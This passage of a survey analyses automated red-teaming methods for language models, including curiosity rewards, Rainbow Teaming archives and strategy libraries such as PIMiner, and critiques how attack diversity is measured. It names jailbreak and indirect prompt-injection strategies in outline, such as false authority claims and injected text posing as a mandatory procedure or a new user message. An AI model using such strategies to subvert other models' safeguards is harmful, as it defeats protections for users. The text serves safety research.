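An attacker can be random and still return to the same few attacks, because entropy doesn't measure whether an attack repeats earlier ones. *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2024) combined an entropy bonus with two novelty rewards, one for low Self-BLEU and one for low embedding similarity, both calculated against everything the attacker had written so far in training. Repeating an attack therefore earned less and less reward.

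Their method produced more diverse attacks than ordinary reinforcement learning, with similar or better success. The main comparison measured diversity in the same two ways as the attacker's training rewards, so it can't rule out reward hacking. A smaller experiment is more convincing because adding the Self-BLEU reward also increased embedding diversity, the opposite of what happened in RL-Hammer's BLEU run. The entropy bonus increased embedding diversity only slightly and left Self-BLEU diversity unchanged.

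The successes need checking too. Against a Llama 2 chat model, Hong and colleagues found 196 prompts whose answers a classifier labelled toxic. Their main text shows four examples. In one answer, the model denies that college football is a real activity. In another, which the classifier rated 94% likely to be toxic, it tells the user that a language model can't become a doctor. Both answers are confused but hardly toxic, so some of the 196 may be the classifier's mistakes. Two of the four prompts also begin with the same six words, although four examples are too few to judge the rest.

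Later in 2024, *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* used the curiosity method as a baseline and described its attacks as "fairly uniform to the human eye" despite their seemingly high diversity scores. The study's own remedy was to remove the topic from each embedding before comparing attacks. It embeds the goals in a training batch, finds the directions in which they vary, and subtracts that part from each attack:

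φ_style(x) = φ(x) − φ(x)P

The matrix P projects a vector onto the goal directions, and subtracting that projection removes the goal from an attack's embedding. For example, if embeddings have two numbers and goals differ only in the first, the attack (0.8, 0.6) becomes (0, 0.6). The attacker writes five attacks in a row for each goal, with its previous ones as input. From the second attack onward, the diversity reward is one minus the highest style similarity to any earlier attack in the row. Training multiplies this by the success reward, so a failed attack gets little reward even if it differs from the earlier ones.

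Removing the goal directions from the embedding would not stop an attacker from raising its diversity score by adding a question about socks. Socks are not among the goals, so most of that question would remain and count as style. The researchers had noticed that adding arbitrary text was an easy way to raise diversity, and they penalised long attacks to discourage it.

Four ways of generating prompt injections differed more on the separate style score than on the ordinary one. Their average style distance ranged from 0.50 to 0.78, while their average embedding distance ranged only from 0.20 to 0.23. The table gives the results for jailbreaks, averaged over ten attacks per goal and three training runs.

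| Attacker | Embedding distance | Style distance | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, shown one example | 0.24 | 0.67 | 1% |
| Rewarded for success alone | 0.02 | 0.05 | 96% |
| Curiosity method | 0.08 | 0.21 | 69% |
| Rewarded for overall novelty | 0.15 | 0.38 | 86% |
| Rewarded for novelty of style | 0.14 | 0.48 | 79% |

The style reward raised style distance, though results varied considerably between runs. The success rates in the table come from a general moderation classifier. When success instead required the target to do what the particular goal specified, the two attackers rewarded for novelty succeeded only 3% of the time. They had mostly learnt to trigger the classifier and ignored the varied goals they had been given.

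### Success on goals outside training

An attacker that has learnt several strategies should do better on goals it hasn't seen, so success on new goals is an indirect test of variety. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker based on Qwen3-8B on one set of goals and tested it on another. Ordinary training made its successful attacks slightly less varied, on average, than those of the untrained model. They then added a diversity term that rewarded each new attack for having low average similarity to a fixed collection of the untrained model's attacks.

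In one setting, adding the diversity term slightly reduced success on the training goals but increased it on the new ones. The successful attacks also became more varied than the untrained model's. In another setting, which had given the best results without the term, training collapsed when the term was added, and the attacker rarely succeeded even on its training goals. Padmakumar and colleagues had given the success and diversity rewards equal weight. They think further tuning might prevent the collapse, but they lacked the computing power to test this.

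The improvement on new goals is better evidence than the diversity score, because the attacker had never trained against the detectors that judged it. Those detectors came from garak, an open-source tool for finding vulnerabilities. The evidence is still thin, because it comes from one successful setting and the detectors make mistakes, such as failing to recognise code in some programming languages. When the researchers read the attacks, they couldn't identify any new features that the diversity term had added.

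Because the term measures distance from a fixed collection, an attacker could earn the full reward by moving to one new kind of attack and repeating it indefinitely. A collection that grows during training, as in the curiosity method, makes that harder.

### Measuring the change to a prompt

Many automated attackers start from a seed prompt and rewrite it, so a tester can compare the rewrites instead of the finished texts. Deng and colleagues did this in their 2025 study of attackers that adopt personas. For each successful prompt, they subtracted the seed's embedding from the prompt's embedding, which gives a vector for the change:

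a_i = φ(successful prompt i) − φ(seed i)

Their "distance to the seed" is the average length of a_i − a_j over all pairs, so it measures how much the changes differ from one another rather than how far each prompt moved from the seed. A second version subtracts the most similar unsuccessful prompt instead of the seed, because a successful prompt and a similar unsuccessful one should differ mainly in whatever made the attack work.

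The new measures sometimes gave different results from the old one. Giving the attacker the persona of a political strategist lowered word diversity (one minus Self-BLEU, counting single words) from 0.61 to 0.49, because the prompts shared the persona's vocabulary. The seed measure barely changed, going from 1.65 to 1.66. Deng and colleagues take the steady seed measure as a sign that the attacks were still sufficiently distinct.

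That doesn't follow from the seed measure alone. Suppose the attacker replaces every seed with the same text c. The difference between two of its changes is then:

(φ(c) − φ(s_i)) − (φ(c) − φ(s_j)) = φ(s_j) − φ(s_i)

The text c cancels out, so the attacker gets credit for the variety of the seeds it was given, even though it wrote the same thing every time. The seed measure does work when the attacker shifts every seed's embedding by the same amount, because all the changes are then equal and the score is zero. The version based on unsuccessful prompts gives a score of zero when the attacker writes the same text every time, because the nearest unsuccessful prompt is then always the same. Irrelevant additions can still inflate the seed measure, and they can inflate the other version if the nearest unsuccessful prompts lack them.

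The follow-up, *PersonaTeaming* (Deng, Jha and colleagues, 2026), tested six target models and kept word diversity as the main measure, to match earlier work. The attacker again scored lower with the two fixed expert personas (0.55 and 0.58) than with no persona (0.59). When the attacker generated new personas as it went, the score rose to 0.63 with expert personas and 0.67 with ordinary-user personas.

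### Checking the reward with something else

RL-Hammer's embedding run shows that adding more diversity measures isn't enough. Adding an irrelevant question changes a text's words, its embedding and a language model's impression of it, so three extra scores agreed with the one the attacker was trained on, and all four were misleading. A useful check has to measure something that the attacker's easiest trick doesn't change.

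Song and colleagues came closer to this by giving larger rewards to attacks that use rare strategies, which a language model labels during training. If seven of eight successful attacks on a request use only strategy A and the eighth uses only B, the raw reward is −log(7/8), or 0.13, for each of the seven and −log(1/8), or 2.08, for the eighth. A second reward favours varied content, measured with embeddings from which the request has been removed. Attacks below a minimum level of success earn neither reward. The researchers evaluated the trained attacker with a separate, more detailed list of strategies. Across three target models, the attacker found 1.6 to 2.0 times as many distinct successful strategies as the strongest competing method.

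The second list played no part in the strategy reward, so this result is less likely to be reward hacking than a high score on the first list would be. If language models apply both lists, both scores can still be wrong in the same way. RL-Hammer's attacker got a perfect score from the strategy judge it trained against, but its embedding similarity stayed at 0.66, about the same as with no diversity reward.

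When an attacker is rewarded for scoring well on a novelty measure, a higher score shows only that it has learnt to raise the score. Evidence of new strategies has to come from a second measure that was not used in training and has different weaknesses. This could be the attacker's success on unfamiliar goals, or people's reading of a sample of attacks after deleting every sentence that isn't needed for the attack to work.

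## Rainbow Teaming and what a full archive shows

A tester who distrusts novelty rewards can decide in advance which kinds of attack to look for and reserve one place for each. Repeating one kind of attack then gains little, because its place is already filled. Quality-diversity search works this way, keeping the best solution found in each of many categories instead of one best solution overall. *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) was the first to use it to attack language models.

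### How the archive fills

Rainbow Teaming adapts MAP-Elites, an algorithm that Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune published in 2015. MAP-Elites sorts solutions into a grid, called the archive, according to a few chosen features. On each pass it picks a stored solution, alters it at random, scores the result and finds which cell it belongs in. It stores the new solution there if the cell is empty or if the new solution outscores the current one, known as the elite.

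In Rainbow Teaming the solutions are prompts. The grid has ten risk categories, such as fraud and self-harm, and ten attack styles, such as slang, misspellings, role play and authority manipulation, which makes 100 cells. A language model writes some prompts to start with, and each later pass goes as follows:

1. The program picks a parent prompt at random from the archive.
2. It picks a destination cell, favouring cells whose current prompt does badly.
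3. A language model called the mutator rewrites the parent twice, first to fit the destination's risk category and then to fit its attack style.
4. A filter discards the new prompt if it shares too many word sequences with its parent.
5. The target answers the new prompt.
6. A judge model compares this answer with the answer to the cell's current prompt and picks the more harmful one. It votes several times, with the order swapped, and the winning prompt keeps the cell.

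The preference for weak cells in step 2 is strong. As Toh, Bhardwaj and Poria (2024), in *Ruby Teaming*, write it for their own version of the method, the chance of choosing a cell is:

P(cell) ∝ exp((1 − F)/t)

Here F is the cell's current fitness, which in Rainbow Teaming is the probability that Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, assigns to the answer being unsafe. With t = 0.1, the value in both studies, the program is about 22,000 times as likely to choose a cell with F = 0 as one with F = 1.

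MAP-Elites sorts each solution into a cell after generating it, whereas Rainbow Teaming chooses the cell first and then uses the mutator to generate a prompt for it. Samvelyan and colleagues chose this order because a classifier could mislabel finished prompts, an undirected mutator might neglect whole categories, and the search shouldn't waste effort on cells that already hold good attacks. The drawback is that each prompt is labelled according to its target cell, which it may not fit.

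### Results on the models of 2023 and 2024

After 2,000 iterations, GPT-4 classified the answers to about 92% of the stored prompts as unsafe when the target was Llama 2-chat 7B or Llama 3-Instruct 8B. The figure was 98% for Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. Newer models have long since replaced all four of these small models. The archive stores one prompt in each of its 100 cells, so these rates measure coverage, not the share of all attempts that succeeded. A rate of 92% means that 92 cells hold an attack that works. The study's table of settings lists a batch size of 32, so 2,000 iterations produce 64,000 candidates, an average of 640 per cell.

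Two simpler searches did worse against Llama 2-chat 7B. One ignored the archive and wrote every prompt from scratch, and the other rewrote prompts only within their own cell. Samvelyan and colleagues conclude that stored attacks work as stepping stones, because a prompt that succeeds for one kind of crime may need only small changes to succeed for another. This helps fill cells, but if small changes are enough to move an attack from one cell to another, many cells may hold basically the same attack.

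How full an archive gets also depends on the target. As measured with Llama Guard, attacks from the archives built against Mistral 7B succeeded 96% of the time on Mistral and 1% of the time on Llama 2-chat 7B. The archives built against Llama 2-chat 7B were about as full (95%), but their attacks also succeeded 64% of the time on Mistral. Two archives with nearly the same coverage can therefore hold attacks of very different strength.

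### After the last cell

Once every cell holds a working attack, coverage is 100% and can't rise further. The archive can still change, but only when new attacks replace existing ones.

Samvelyan and colleagues compared two rules for replacing prompts. Under the first, a new prompt replaced the one in its cell if Llama Guard gave the response to it a higher probability of being unsafe. That probability soon reached its maximum of 1, and the archive almost stopped changing. The first rule also did better than the second when Llama Guard judged the responses but worse when GPT-4 did, which suggests reward hacking. Under the second rule, the pairwise comparison in step 6, replacements continued even after successful prompts had filled the archive, which they describe as a more open-ended search.

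The archive can keep replacing prompts without finding new strategies, though. A new prompt can replace the old one by using the same strategy to get a slightly more harmful answer. A prompt with a new strategy is rejected if its answer is milder, and if it is accepted, it overwrites the strategy that was there before. If an attacker finds four strategies that all work in the cell for fraud and role play, the archive ends up with one of them and no record of the other three.

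*Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025) reports both coverage and a QD-score, which is the sum of the toxicity scores of all stored prompts. The QD-score keeps rising after coverage stops, but it doesn't measure novelty either. Replacing a prompt that scores 0.7 with one that scores 0.9 adds 0.2, whether or not the strategy is new.

"Coverage" can also mean either the share of cells that hold anything at all, which is the usual meaning in quality-diversity work, or the share that hold a successful attack. In one experiment, Rainbow Teaming searched for trivia questions that Llama 2-chat 7B would get wrong. A question that failed could still fill an empty cell, with a fitness of 0.1 instead of 1. Under the first definition, Rainbow Teaming reached 97% coverage with a mean fitness of 0.91, and a search that wrote each question from scratch reached 90% with a mean fitness of 0.79. If those averages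 are over the occupied cells, about 87% of all cells held a working question in the first search and 69% in the second, a difference of 18 points rather than 7.

A full archive can also leave out successful attacks. Samvelyan and colleagues built 15 archives against Llama 2-chat 7B and trained the model to refuse the prompts in 12 of them. On the 300 prompts in the other three, the success rate fell from 92% to 0.3%. But when they ran the whole search again on the retrained model, the success rate reached 39%, so the 12 archives had evidently left out a good deal. We can't tell from the success rates whether the new attacks used new strategies or old ones in wording that the training had missed. Either way, a tester who relied on the 300 held-out prompts would have thought the model almost invulnerable. Samvelyan (2024) reports in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* that the method later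 helped evaluate and improve the safety of Meta's Llama 3 models.

### One strategy in many cells

Suppose a tester attacks the library chatbot, which must never reveal how a novel ends, using a grid of ten genres by ten styles. The first successful prompt claims to come from the head librarian. The mutator rewrites it in slang, then as a riddle, then as a scene in a Victorian reading room, and each version keeps the claim because the mutator's instructions don't require removing it. If that claim alone is enough to make the chatbot reveal an ending, all 100 cells fill, giving 100% coverage and ten apparent styles even though every attack uses the same strategy.

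Rainbow Teaming has no step that would catch this. The judge receives the answers but not the prompts. Two classifiers score the finished archive. Llama Guard checks that the answer fits the cell's risk category, and GPT-4 checks only that it is unsafe, so neither checks the attack style. The styles also overlap, since role play, hypotheticals and historical scenarios can all present a request as fiction, as nearly all of Bullwinkel and colleagues' attacks did. Slang and misspellings change a prompt's wording more than its strategy.

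Samvelyan and colleagues knew that the categories overlap and added the similarity filter to keep near-identical prompts out. They also ran the search without it:

| | With filter | Without filter |
|---|---|---|
| Stored prompts that succeed (GPT-4) | 92% | 99% |
| Self-BLEU (lower is more varied) | 0.42 | 0.79 |
| Compression ratio (lower is more varied) | 3.10 | 6.35 |

The compression ratio is how many times smaller a standard program can make the text, so it rises with repetition. Without the filter, the search reused its most effective prompts across cells, and its archive had better coverage but was far more repetitive than the filtered one.

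The filter discarded about 24% of the rewritten prompts and clearly reduced copying. But it compares each prompt only with its parent, so two children of the same parent can differ from it and still match each other. It also compares only wording, so the head librarian's claim would get through as soon as the mutator rephrased the message around it.

Some later methods label attacks differently. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* has a language model read each finished prompt and name its style. This would catch a prompt that didn't match its assigned style, but the model might well label the Victorian scene a historical scenario and miss the claim inside it. *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* (2026) searches over strategies instead of prompt text and labels its cells by strategy and encoding. *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming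 of Large Language Models* (2026) drops the grid and groups prompts with compatible texts into "species". This removes the fixed list of categories, but the groups depend on the text again.

A grid can also miss differences between attacks. *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* (2026) used a 5 × 5 grid to search for flaws in models that grade the steps of a mathematical solution. According to the paper, two attacks in the same cell may differ substantially in meaning, and entirely new kinds may lie outside the grid. Filling such a grid therefore covers only the kinds of attack its designers thought of.

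Deleting parts of an attack exposes padding and can also test whether its label is correct. If the slang version fails when the head librarian's claim is removed but still works when the slang is removed, slang is the wrong label for that cell.

### When the judge is wrong

A search that tries each cell many times also magnifies the judge's mistakes. Suppose that a target has no weakness at all and that the judge wrongly reports success on a share e of the answers. If the errors are independent and the attacker makes n attempts in a cell, the chance that the cell fills is:

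P(filled) = 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

With e = 0.02 and 50 attempts, this is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 0.64. The tester sees 64% coverage on a target that no attack has beaten. The success rate per attempt would be only 2%, which might raise suspicion, but a tester who reports only coverage would miss it. To keep false coverage to 5%, the judge's error rate would have to be about 0.1%. At 640 attempts per cell, even that rate would fill 47% of the cells.

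A judge's wrong acceptances and wrong rejections partly cancel out in a single measurement, but not in an archive, where a wrongly rejected attack can be tried again while a wrongly accepted one occupies a cell. If the same judge supplies the fitness, the search then focuses on the cells that still have no accepted attack, which gives them more chances to be filled by mistake.

If the errors were independent, rerunning every stored prompt would remove most of these false successes, leaving about one of the 64 in the example. Rerunning helps much less when the judge makes the same mistake consistently, because the search will have selected prompts that exploit it. Rainbow Teaming is partly protected because one model chooses which prompts to keep and two other classifiers score the finished archive.

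Four of the researchers also labelled 100 answers by hand and called 70% of them unsafe on average, compared with 66% for GPT-4 and 77% for Llama Guard. Two annotators agreed on 83% of the answers, an annotator and GPT-4 on 81%, and an annotator and Llama Guard on 78%. Samvelyan and colleagues take this as support for using the classifiers in place of people. But these figures imply that of the 30 answers a typical annotator called safe, Llama Guard called about 14 or 15 unsafe. GPT-4 called 7 or 8 of them unsafe, about as many as a second annotator would, so its counts seem more trustworthy.

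The two classifiers' results differed more when the target was harder to attack. On Llama 2-chat 7B without a system prompt, the success rate was 92% as measured by GPT-4 and 95% by Llama Guard. With an older system prompt that stressed safety, the rates were 51% and 74%. Llama Guard's rate was higher even though it had the stricter task of matching each answer to its risk category.

A larger disagreement appeared when Samvelyan and colleagues applied the method to JailbreakBench, a public list of 100 harmful behaviours. They generated 1,000 prompts, ten for each behaviour. Llama Guard counted 66 successes, covering 41% of the behaviours, while the benchmark's own classifier counted 8, covering 7%.

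In a cybersecurity version of the search, the judge that filled the archive had the same design as the test that scored it. By that test, all 100 prompts succeeded against each of four targets, but human experts put the success rates at 94%, 92%, 80% and 80%. So for two of the targets, the archive looked full even though experts judged a fifth of its prompts unsuccessful.

### Evenness, and a search with a memory

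Two indices that ecologists use for species show how evenly successes are spread over the categories, which coverage leaves out. If p_i is the share of successes in category i and S is the number of categories, then:

H = −Σ_i p_i · ln p_i

Shannon evenness = H / ln S

Simpson's index = 1 − Σ_i p_i²

Shannon evenness is 1 when every category has the same number of successes and 0 when one category has them all. Taking the exponential of the Shannon entropy H gives an effective number of categories, and the Vendi score is also the exponential of an entropy. Simpson's index is the chance that two successes drawn at random, with replacement, belong to different categories.

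Suppose an attacker has 100 successes across ten categories, with 91 in one category and one in each of the other nine. Coverage is 100%. The entropy H is −0.91·ln 0.91 − 9·0.01·ln 0.01, or 0.50. Dividing by ln 10 gives an evenness of about 0.22, and exp(0.50) gives about 1.65 effective categories. Simpson's index is 0.17, against a maximum of 0.90 for ten categories.

Toh and colleagues used both indices to evaluate Ruby Teaming, which adds a memory to the Rainbow Teaming archive. For each cell, Ruby Teaming stores the last three successful rewrites with a short critique of each and gives them to the mutator. Against Llama 2-chat 7B, their own version of Rainbow Teaming levelled off near a 52% success rate, while Ruby Teaming reached about 74%.

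The plateau at 52% was thus a limit of the search, since the same models found more weaknesses in the same target once they had a memory. In the risk category of specialised financial, medical or legal advice, the search succeeded in none of the ten cells without the memory and in seven with it. Samvelyan and colleagues had reached 92% on the same target, using different categories and a different classifier. Toh and colleagues couldn't reproduce that result exactly, which they attribute mainly to their mutator being a tenth of the size.

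A longer memory didn't always help. After 1,000 iterations, the success rate was 62% with two remembered prompts per cell, 65% with three and 49% with four.

Ruby Teaming scored higher than Rainbow Teaming on both indices, with an evenness of 0.95 compared with 0.89 and a Simpson's index of 0.90 compared with 0.87. Toh and colleagues calculated both indices over the 11 risk categories, so they measure the variety of topics but not of strategies.

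Much of the difference in evenness may also be an effect of the grid. Each risk category has ten cells, so it can't contribute more than ten successes, which rules out the extreme imbalance in the example above. The lowest possible evenness rises with the number of successes. It is 0.88 for Ruby Teaming, which had 81 successes, and 0.75 for Rainbow Teaming, which had 59. Each archive sits a little under three-fifths of the way from its minimum to its maximum. The two were therefore about equally even relative to what the grid allowed, and the advantage of Ruby Teaming's memory was more successes and one more category.

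### A hundred prompts in each cell

Rewording successful prompts is an easy way to get more of them. Toh and colleagues asked GPT-4 to reword each of their 81 successful prompts five ways. They obtained 271 new prompts, of which 61% worked. This tripled their collection of successful prompts, although they had told GPT-4 to keep the risk category and attack style similar.

*RainbowPlus* (Dang, Ngo and Hy, 2025) removes the limit of one prompt per cell. It adds a prompt to its cell whenever a judge model gives the target model's answer a probability above 0.6 of being unsafe, and it keeps the earlier ones. Several strategies can then share a cell instead of replacing one another. Against Ministral-8B, RainbowPlus collected 10,418 prompts on average, while Rainbow Teaming kept 100.

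The 100 is just the size of the grid. Rainbow Teaming may have generated and discarded many other successful prompts, so the comparison measures how many each search kept rather than how many it found. A fair comparison would count every success in both searches over the same number of attempts.

Dang and colleagues report that RainbowPlus produced about 100 times as many prompts as Rainbow Teaming without losing diversity. Both scored about 0.84 on diversity, measured as one minus Self-BLEU. But Self-BLEU is slow to compute on large collections, so they calculated it on a reduced version of RainbowPlus that keeps only the best prompt in each cell. The 0.84 describes about a hundred prompts, one from each cell. The other ten thousand could be near-copies of those hundred and the score would be the same. The search drops similar candidates before testing them, which should limit copying within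 a batch, but the score doesn't measure how well this works over a whole run.

The headline success rate of 95.55% also comes from the reduced version, on one of six sets of starting prompts. The full collection succeeded 87.39% of the time on that set, still far above Rainbow Teaming's 54.36%.

An archive that only grows could become saturated in a way that an archive with one prompt per cell can't. If the program draws parents uniformly from all stored prompts, a cell with 500 prompts supplies 50 times as many parents as a cell with ten, and the easiest kinds of attack dominate the next generation. Drawing a cell first and then a prompt within it would prevent this. Dang and colleagues say that the sampling is uniform, but not whether it is uniform over prompts or over cells. They list the hand-made categories as one of the method's limitations.

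### OpenRT's near-zero diversity score

Rainbow Teaming came close to last in a January 2026 comparison of how varied the prompts from different attack methods are. *OpenRT* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) put 37 methods into one software framework and tested them on HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests. For each method, it reports the mean embedding distance between successful prompts against GPT-5.2. EvoSynth, which evolves attacks as computer code, scored 0.820, and PAIR, in which a language model keeps refining a prompt for one request, scored 0.787. Rainbow Teaming scored below 0.001, and the paper reports that the method produced virtually identical prompts for different requests.

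They also observe that more diverse attacks don't always succeed more often. Mousetrap, which wraps requests in layers of logic, succeeded on 97.5% of requests with a diversity score of only 0.174, while a tree-search method with more varied attacks succeeded on 11%.

Rainbow Teaming's diversity score is hard to interpret because the method succeeded on only 0.5% of requests against GPT-5.2. All the success rates in the comparison are multiples of 0.5, which suggests 200 requests and therefore a single success. A single prompt forms no pairs, so the formula that Wang and colleagues give divides by zero. The reported score must be a default or come from some other set of prompts. HADES, an attack that uses images, raises the same doubt, with a success rate of 0% and a diversity score of 0.604.

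Two other image attacks, JOOD and CS-DJ, also scored below 0.001, even though JOOD succeeded on 65% of requests and so had plenty of pairs to compare. Both attacks may vary the image while keeping the text fixed, and the distance between texts would not measure that variation.

Even with enough successes, the comparison would not have tested the archive's purpose, which is to return a whole grid of prompts in different styles. In OpenRT, each method takes one request and returns one prompt, and Samvelyan and colleagues warn that Rainbow Teaming is less suited to producing a prompt for a specific behaviour. HarmBench's requests also cover subjects from cybercrime to harassment, so any method that leaves the request readable should get some distance between prompts just because the requests differ. A score near zero suggests that the returned prompts hardly contained the requests, which points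 more to a problem in the implementation or the calculation than to a search that had stopped finding new prompts.

An earlier result gives the opposite ranking. On JailbreakBench, where Samvelyan and colleagues did adapt the method to specific behaviours, Rainbow Teaming had a Self-BLEU of 0.51 and PAIR with the same mutator had 0.74 (lower is more varied). The measures, targets and implementations all differ, so neither ranking refutes the other. A better test would be to compare several successful prompts for the same request in OpenRT's results on Gemini 3 Pro Preview, where its version of Rainbow Teaming succeeded on 73.5% of requests, or about 147 if there were 200. This would show whether the styles in the grid produce different attacks.

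## Strategy libraries that feed old attacks back into the search

A strategy library stores descriptions of how attacks work, usually with successful examples, whereas Rainbow Teaming's archive stores finished prompts. The attacker reads some of the library's entries before it writes its next attack. *AutoDAN-Turbo* (2024) built an early library of this kind for jailbreaks. Starting from what has already worked wastes fewer attempts, but it also makes the next success more likely to resemble earlier ones.

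### What AutoRedTeamer and PIMiner store

*AutoRedTeamer* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) began with four jailbreak methods that people had devised. A second agent searched recent research papers for more, wrote code for the promising ones and tested them before adding them to the library. The system's memory has three parts. The first lists past test cases and the attacks used on them, the second tracks each attack's success rate, cost and similar figures, along with the combinations that worked best, and the third records what the attacker has already tried on the current case. For each new case, the system looks up past cases with similar embeddings, and a language model uses these records to pick the next attack.

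*Agent Against Agent* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) presents PIMiner, a system built for indirect prompt injection that starts with an empty strategy library. PIMiner keeps a text file for each strategy it discovers, with a general recipe, the targets and tasks the strategy suits, the conditions under which it fails, and every successful example. Ruby Teaming's memory holds far less, with only three successes per cell.

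For each scenario, a language model called the router picks up to three files. The attacker reads them, along with notes from earlier scenarios in the same batch, and gets ten tries. After the batch, another model, the digester, sorts the successful attacks. It adds an attack to an existing file if the file already describes how the attack works, and widens the file's stated scope if the attack used a known strategy on a new kind of task. It creates a new file only when no existing file describes how the attack works, so an attack that is merely reworded shouldn't get its own file.

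### What reuse gains

Zhou and colleagues tested how much their system's memory contributes by removing it. The full system succeeded against GPT-4o on 69% of HarmBench requests, using 16 model calls per request. Without the memory, it succeeded on 43% and used 24 calls. When the program picked attacks at random, it succeeded on 12%. The language model's choice of attacks thus accounts for 31 of the 57 points between random choice and the full system, and the memory accounts for the other 26.

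PIMiner's library helped against four targets that weren't used to build it. Together, the library and the notes from the current batch raised the average share of scenarios broken within ten tries by 19.8 points with one attacker model and 17.8 with another. Each also helped on its own. The router, which gives the attacker only part of the library to read, had a smaller effect. It lowered success by 1.2 points for the first attacker and raised it by 7.5 points for the second, while shortening their inputs by 43% and 61%. The test set has only 21 scenarios per target, so the 1.2-point difference could be a single scenario.

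Libraries also work with other attackers. Wang and colleagues gave PIMiner's library to PAIR, the prompt-refining method, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the attacker. PAIR's success rate against GPT-4o-mini rose from 14% to 52% of scenarios. *AutoDAN-Turbo* had already reported that a fixed library worked with new targets and new attackers.

Building PIMiner's library took at most 1,600 attempts (eight batches of 20 scenarios, with ten tries each) and cost about $20 in calls to the targets, not counting the subscription used to run the attacker. Wang and colleagues estimate that reinforcement learning can take 10,000 calls and cost more than $100 against a target such as GPT-5.

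These ablations measured success and efficiency, not whether a library helps an attacker find more kinds of attack. As evidence of diversity, Zhou and colleagues present a plot of embeddings in which AutoRedTeamer's test cases spread more widely than PAIR's, though the spread may reflect wording or topic rather than kinds of attack. They also compared the attacks chosen for the first and last tenths of the HarmBench requests. They describe the later mix as more diverse in one place and as favouring efficient, effective attacks in another. Both descriptions may be true, but the paper gives no figures for either.

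### How reuse alone can cause saturation

A simple model shows what reuse does to the rate of discovery. Suppose a loop has recorded N successes, of which n_k used strategy k. The next success follows these rules:

P(new strategy) = α/(α + N)

P(strategy k again) = n_k/(α + N)

The constant α sets how readily the loop tries a new strategy. An old strategy's chance of reuse is proportional to its number of past successes, as if the loop picked one stored success at random and imitated it. This is the Chinese restaurant process, named after an imaginary restaurant where new customers tend to join the fullest tables.

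Adding up the chances of a new strategy at each success gives the expected number of strategies, K:

E[K] = Σ α/(α + n), for n = 0 to N − 1

For large N, an integral is a good approximation to the sum:

E[K] ≈ ∫₀ᴺ α/(α + x) dx = α·ln(1 + N/α)

With α = 3, the model gives these figures:

| Successes so far | Expected strategies | Chance that the next success is new |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 11 | 2.9% |
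| 1,000 | about 17 | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | about 24 | 0.03% |

Increasing the number of successes from 100 to 10,000 only slightly more than doubles the number of strategies. If the chance of a new strategy had stayed at 2.9% after the first 100 successes, the next 9,900 would have added nearly 290 strategies.

The formula doesn't include the target's weaknesses. The model assumes an unlimited supply of undiscovered strategies, yet prior saturation alone nearly stops discovery, because each success makes imitation more likely.

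The model also concentrates successes in a few strategies, much as PIMiner's library does. Wang and colleagues report seven strategies. One, in which the injected text is presented as a mandatory procedure, has 50 stored examples, and another, which imitates a new user message, has 29. Together they make up about 80% of the examples, while the other five have between one and eight each. Damianakis and Psounis cite the 80% figure as an example of how searches rewarded only for success return to what already worked.

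Each stored example is one successful attack, so the library represents roughly 100 successes. With α set to about 1.7, the model produces seven strategies after 100 successes and predicts only about 11 after 1,000. With the same α, the two most common strategies would hold about 73% of successes on average in a long run, even though the model treats all strategies as equally effective. A share near 80% is therefore weak evidence that PIMiner's two most common strategies work better than the rest, since they may just have been found early. Matching the count of seven doesn't confirm the model either, because some value of α would fit almost any count.

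### Where real loops depart from the model

In PIMiner's examples, the mix of strategies depends on the target as well as the attacker's model. GPT-5-nano supplied 18 of the 29 examples of the imitated user message, and Claude Haiku 4.5 supplied 23 of the 50 examples of the false procedure. All eight examples of a third strategy came from Claude Sonnet 4.5. A new target may therefore restart discovery in a library that has stopped growing.

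PIMiner also doesn't choose strategies in proportion to their successes. Its router picks files by how well they fit the scenario, so a strategy with 50 examples takes up one of the three places, the same as a strategy with one example. That should make reuse more even than in the model. Other rules favour old strategies, however. The router's instructions allow a start from scratch only when no stored strategy plausibly fits, and the digester must prefer an existing file to a new one. Success on a new kind of task also widens a strategy's stated scope, so a successful strategy fits more scenarios over time and the router has fewer occasions to start from scratch.

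AutoRedTeamer takes new strategies from published research, so its supply doesn't depend on its own past successes. Against Llama-3.1-70B, it succeeded on 75% of requests with only the human-devised attacks, 78% with only the attacks its agent had added, and 82% with both. Published research can keep a library growing after the attacker no longer produces new attacks of its own, but only as fast as researchers publish attacks the library lacks.

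The model also treats every new strategy as fully distinct, but a new library entry may only slightly vary an old one. Li, Li and Shao (2026), in *TreeTeaming*, call this "strategy collapse" and attribute it to storing strategies in an unstructured list. Their own system, which attacks models that read both images and text, groups strategies under broader ideas in a tree. Replacing the tree with a flat list lowered success against GPT-4o from 87.6% to 71.8% of requests. It also lowered strategy diversity, measured as an entropy, from 2.705 to 2.538, with similar drops on two other targets. The entropy is calculated from embeddings of the strategies' names and prompts, so part of the drop could reflect wording.

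TreeTeaming also limits reuse directly. It refines the most successful strategy that passes a threshold, but never refines any strategy more than twice, so a popular strategy can't keep benefiting from its past successes. When no strategy qualifies, it has to propose a new one.

### A library that kept growing without adding variety

*AutoRISE* (Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri, 2026) measured attack novelty and success rate as a library grew. A coding agent improved a jailbreak-writing program over 30 rounds against GPT-4.1. In one version, the agent could add templates to a library and adjust settings but could not change how the program worked. It added seven templates. Each restored novelty for only one or two rounds, and the average embedding distance levelled off near 0.40 however large the library became. Meanwhile, the success rate per attempt rose as high as 83%.

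The brief recoveries in novelty are partly a result of how it was measured. A prompt counted as novel if its similarity to every prompt from the previous three rounds was below 0.85. From the second round onward, a new template's prompts are therefore compared with its own earlier ones, and if they resemble one another, they stop counting as novel almost at once. The embedding distance, which stayed level, is better evidence of saturation because it doesn't depend on the three-round window.

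The agent's score also gave little weight to novelty, which counted for 10% of the total, compared with 60% for success. All else being equal, an edit that raised the success rate by 17 percentage points would have improved the score even if it reduced novelty from its maximum to zero.

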